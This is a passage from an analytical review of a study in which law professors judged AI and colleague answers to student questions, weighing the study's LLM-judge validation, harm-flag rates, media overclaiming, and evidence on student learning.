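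This check is fairly easy to pass, because most of the professors usually chose a model's answer over a colleague's. A machine that always chose the model's answer would also match most of the majorities. Agreement on those comparisons doesn't show that Maverick can identify the better of two models' answers, and the new ranking depends mostly on comparisons between models. A separate check on comparisons between Gemini and NotebookLM would have been more informative.

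Machine judges can also make serious mistakes about law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct analysis when it marked three model-written answers to a Polish legal exam. Nagl reports that it gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while human examiners had failed all three with 8 to 37. Nagl also describes a study of Thai bar exams in which examiners disagreed about how to grade some answers, and none of 26 machine judges reproduced the defensible minority view. If Maverick behaves similarly, it will tend to reward conventional answers.

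Salinas and colleagues are cautious about the order of closely ranked systems, and their confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat 42,652 judgements by one model about 40 questions as independent. Their finding that newer systems also beat these professors' quick answers is more believable, because the 2025 models had already done so when humans rated the answers.

### What the choice measured

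The professors chose the answer they would rather give a student. Their instructions were to consider clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but to go with their overall judgement. Nobody separately checked the answers for accuracy, although this would have been fairly easy for the 24 questions with clear answers.

The researchers expected each comparison to take about 45 seconds, roughly the time it takes to read two 90-word answers. That leaves no time to look up a case. These professors teach the material every year and would notice many mistakes immediately, but they could miss a subtle one. Like the clinicians who compared medical answers, they may have preferred the answer that seemed more accurate to them, even when it wasn't.

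The harm flags are the study's closest measure of serious error. One professor's answers had a harm rate of nearly 40%. Without that professor, the average for professors would fall from 12% to about 10%, still almost three times the rate for the models. Raters may have overlooked more problems in the models' answers because the writing was more fluent. For the true rates to be equal, raters would have had to notice a harmful answer from a model less than a third as often as one from a colleague. This is possible, but it would be a large difference for people who know the subject so well.

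Some coverage claimed more than the study showed. The ABA Journal headline *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* makes a claim about tutoring, but no students took part in the study. TaxProf Blog's *Law Professors Prefer AI Answers* (2026) wrongly gives the number of participants as 40, but correctly says that whether students would learn as well is a separate question.

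Salinas and colleagues call the result an encouraging first sign, not proof that students would benefit. They cite an experiment in which people remembered slightly less after reading summaries by language models than after searching the web. Nyarko mentions another experiment, in which students who had used AI on one problem gave up sooner on the next, when they had to work without it. He thinks short answers to students' questions carry less risk than help with homework.

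The professors' preferences may conflict with what helps students learn. They tended to reject answers with more questions and guiding phrases, though research on teaching often recommends both. Perhaps they thought a student with a quick question deserved a direct answer, or perhaps the study's measure was too crude to capture good guidance.

*StudentBench* (2026) measured learning directly. It compared AI tutoring with human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study, and found equivalent gains. Because it covered a different subject and used whole conversations, it doesn't show how much law students would learn from short answers. Salinas and colleagues propose giving randomly chosen students in a contracts course access to an AI tutor, then measuring how much students with and without access learn.
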